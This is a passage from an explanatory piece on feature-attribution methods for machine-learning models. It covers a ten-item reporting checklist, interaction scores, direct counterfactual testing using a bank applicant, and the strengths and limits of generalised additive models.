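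These cases show that the misreadings appear in published work, but not how common they are. Another reason to worry is that explanations made participants more confident but not more accurate in the study of fraud reviews by Oliveira e Silva and colleagues.

### What would help

The cheapest remedy is to report more. Sarpong and Commey propose a checklist of ten items:

1. the model and the score
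2. what counts as a feature, and whether the display shows signed, absolute or normalised values
3. the reference
4. the value function
5. the path or sampling method
6. the axioms that the method satisfies
7. the approximation budget and its uncertainty
8. the result of a sanity check, such as whether the attributions change when the model's weights are replaced by random ones
9. a measure of faithfulness or stability
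10. known failure modes

The first four items would prevent most of the confusions about units and references described in earlier sections. For instance, a monthly report that named its background data would show that the applicant's income attribution fell because the average customer had become richer. But no item explicitly covers the attribution's unit or the size of the interactions that the method has split, though both would be easy to add. A complete checklist also cannot be used to distinguish model A from model B, because the two have the same score, reference and attribution.

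Adding interaction scores distinguishes some models that single-feature attributions cannot, such as x₁ + x₂ + x₃ and x₁ + 2x₂x₃. The scores still depend on the choice of index and reference. They don't help with the quadratic model or the two income models, where the difficulty comes from a curve in one feature and an interaction score of zero would be correct. Shapley residuals have the same limitation.

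Testing a change directly gives the best evidence about its effect. For the bank's rejected applicant, switching salary to "high" leads to approval, switching savings to "low" makes no difference, and switching employment to "unemployed" also leads to approval. The last result is not useful as advice, but the bank should want to know about it. Testing one change at a time can miss joint effects, however. The approved applicant would still be approved after losing either the job or the savings, but would be rejected after losing both. Testing every combination soon takes too many runs, so the user has to choose which changes to test.

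Someone who needs to know the function itself is usually better off with a model whose function can be read directly. In a generalised additive model with a few pair terms, a reader can look up what happens to the score at any income. On the bicycle rental data from *InstaSHAP*, such a model explained slightly more of the variation than a neural network did. For tasks with many features that matter only together, *Sum-of-Parts* (2023) proposes networks that attribute their predictions to learned groups of features. The paper also proves that attributions to single features fail even for very simple functions with one group of correlated features, and that attributions to groups can succeed.

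Explicit models also have limits. When features are correlated, several different sets of curves can fit the data equally well, and the size of a pair term depends on the chosen rule, such as functional ANOVA. Explicit models can also be much less accurate than more complicated ones, as with the bird photographs in *InstaSHAP*. Fitting an additive model afterwards to imitate a neural network doesn't solve this, because its curves describe the network only as well as its predictions match the network's. For a loan or bail decision based on a dozen columns, it makes sense to fit the explicit model first and then check how much accuracy a more complicated one would add.
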